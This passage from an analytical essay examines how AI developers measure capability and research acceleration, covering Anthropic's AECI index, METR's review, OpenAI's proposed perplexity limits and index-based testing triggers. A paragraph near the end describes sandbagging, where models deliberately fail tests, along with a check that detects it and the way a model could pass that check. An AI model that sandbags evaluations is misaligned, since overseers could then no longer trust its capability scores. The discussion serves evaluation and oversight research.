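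The AECI was also least precise for Mythos Preview, the model whose score mattered most, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it and few were left to estimate its score. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight. As with the ECI, even splitting one benchmark in two would change the result. Anthropic did find that the ratio stayed fairly stable when it removed families of benchmarks. It also recalculated the index at each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time.

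### Why Anthropic discounted the bend

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. When it interviewed its researchers, they attributed the identifiable gains to human work. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

The company also pointed out that the slope can't show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute, because any AI help in building that model came from earlier ones. This counts against using the slope as a threshold, since a warning based on it will always come at least one generation late.

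The third reason concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four compared with having no AI help. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would double only with a multiplier about ten times larger, because research also needs computing power. If progress rises as a fixed power of output, these figures imply an exponent e with

$$40^{e}=2,\qquad e\approx 0.19,\qquad 4^{0.19}\approx 1.3$$

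so a fourfold gain in output would speed up progress by only 30%. With an exponent of 0.5, it would double progress exactly. The conclusion therefore depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the other input, arguing that a true fourfold speed-up of all staff work is very unlikely. If so, the evidence is worse than Anthropic thought, but its conclusion is safer.

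Finally, Anthropic followed up early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself and found them overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The decision rested mainly on the judgment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, not on any of this. The officer concluded that Mythos Preview wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, based on conversations with employees and on how research was going. An automated set of research tasks was no help, because Mythos Preview and the models just before it already beat top human performance on it. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February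 risk report, which also relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic gave the slope the more modest role of ruling out acceleration. The argument is that if the index shows no speed-up, AI can't be causing one. But slower growth in computing power could offset faster algorithmic progress. The Rosetta Stone paper roughly estimates that better algorithms contributed about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that leading models gained each year, and more computing power contributed the rest. If computing power stopped growing while AI made algorithmic progress 83% faster, the slope would still be about 0.55 units per year.

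### From April to November

Anthropic placed the later Claude Opus 4.7 about 1 AECI point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview itself. In June, it described Mythos 5's research abilities as on the expected trendline. This is reassuring only if that trendline is the old one, because a threshold defined as a doubling needs a fixed baseline. Anthropic continued to report the AECI's trajectory in the Claude Opus 5 system card.

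In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research but put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

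The review was part of an eleven-week assessment in which METR studied the acceleration from inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that the AECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Half a year of extra data had narrowed Anthropic's April range, but not enough to show whether the ratio was above or below 2. If we treat the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the ratio is above 2 is roughly 40% to 55%.

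The estimate also depends on which developers' models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Under either explanation, part of the pattern would come from how the benchmarks relate to the models, not from the pace of research.

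Even a perfectly measured slope ratio would not show what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress had doubled, that share would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. The total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to have doubled it. METR considered the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

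Outsiders can't check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Nobody outside Anthropic can recompute the AECI either, because it is made mostly of internal benchmarks.

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies if the company either observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It declared the threshold met in November when the estimate was 1.9, although a slope ratio that might have been above 4 had not triggered it in April. Both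 decisions depended on judgement about causes and future models.

### A limit on perplexity

At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a very different number. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each one. Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

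$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives that piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity avoids several weaknesses of an index. It doesn't require stitching old and new benchmarks together or choosing an S-shaped curve, and a good text doesn't saturate as quickly as an exam. However, someone still has to choose the text, just as someone has to choose the benchmarks for an index. OpenAI's published record of its own models uses the company's code, and a ranking on code could differ from a ranking on medical papers or novels.

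Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is well supported. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had already rejected perplexity as a measure because it doesn't capture improvements from later stages of training, such as those used to produce reasoning models. In the Qwen experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning more than doubled the model's score on competition mathematics, while the base model's perplexity stayed the same. A limit on base-model perplexity would have applied equally to both versions, but an index of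 task scores would have shown the improvement.

Kaplan's other objections apply to any single number, including an index. A company can lower its perplexity by training on text that resembles the test, and it can stay under a perplexity limit by stopping the first stage of training early and making up the difference with reinforcement learning. A company near a limit on a capability index could similarly let its model get worse at skills that count towards the index but that few customers want, and keep improving the profitable ones, even if those were the dangerous ones. Altman and Brockman's limits, however, would require evidence of safeguards rather than ban models that exceed them, so the number would mainly determine when a company has to produce that evidence.

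### An index as a trigger for testing

That is the role in which an index can work. A trigger doesn't have to identify dangerous models. It has to catch nearly all of them, and direct tests can then clear the harmless ones. It therefore needs a margin for error. In the example with a danger line at 1.5, suppose we want at most a 1% chance that a model just below the trigger is dangerous. The formula gives these triggers:

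| Correlation between index and hazard | Trigger | Share of all models to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 0.13 | 45% |
| 0.70 | −0.23 | 59% |

Only about 7% of models are over the danger line, so even with a correlation of 0.9, most of the tests would be on harmless models. That is reasonable if the burden of a test is small compared with the harm from a missed danger. With a correlation of 0.7, the trigger is below the average model's index score, and testing every model would be simpler. An index is useful as a trigger only for hazards known to correlate closely with it, and a company can identify those hazards only by testing for them directly on many models, including some below the trigger.

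Risk thresholds must use scores in each hazardous field alongside the index, because the index will miss a model that is strong in only one field. Model B in the first example had an average index and would not have set off a trigger at 0.54, but a separate limit on cybersecurity scores would have caught it. Anthropic follows this principle by making separate judgements on weapons, cyber attacks and AI research.

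A trigger also fails if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on the tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for models that fail easy questions while passing hard ones. On a benchmark of harmful requests, their check caught at least 80% of cases where they had instructed a model to change its behaviour on only some questions. It also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. A model that changes its behaviour on every question can pass this check, and catching it requires a record of its earlier scores.

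Direct tests also have limits. They saturate like other benchmarks, as Anthropic's research tasks did. Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

A trigger for the rate of progress should be well below the speed-up that would count as dangerous, perhaps at a ratio of 1.5 if the concern is a doubling. It will often raise false alarms, since the bend test in the Rosetta Stone paper did so in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. An alarm would lead to an investigation like METR's, with access to internal data and interviews with researchers. If the evaluator fixes the benchmark battery, the breakpoint and the baseline period in advance, a company at least can't choose them after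 seeing the result.
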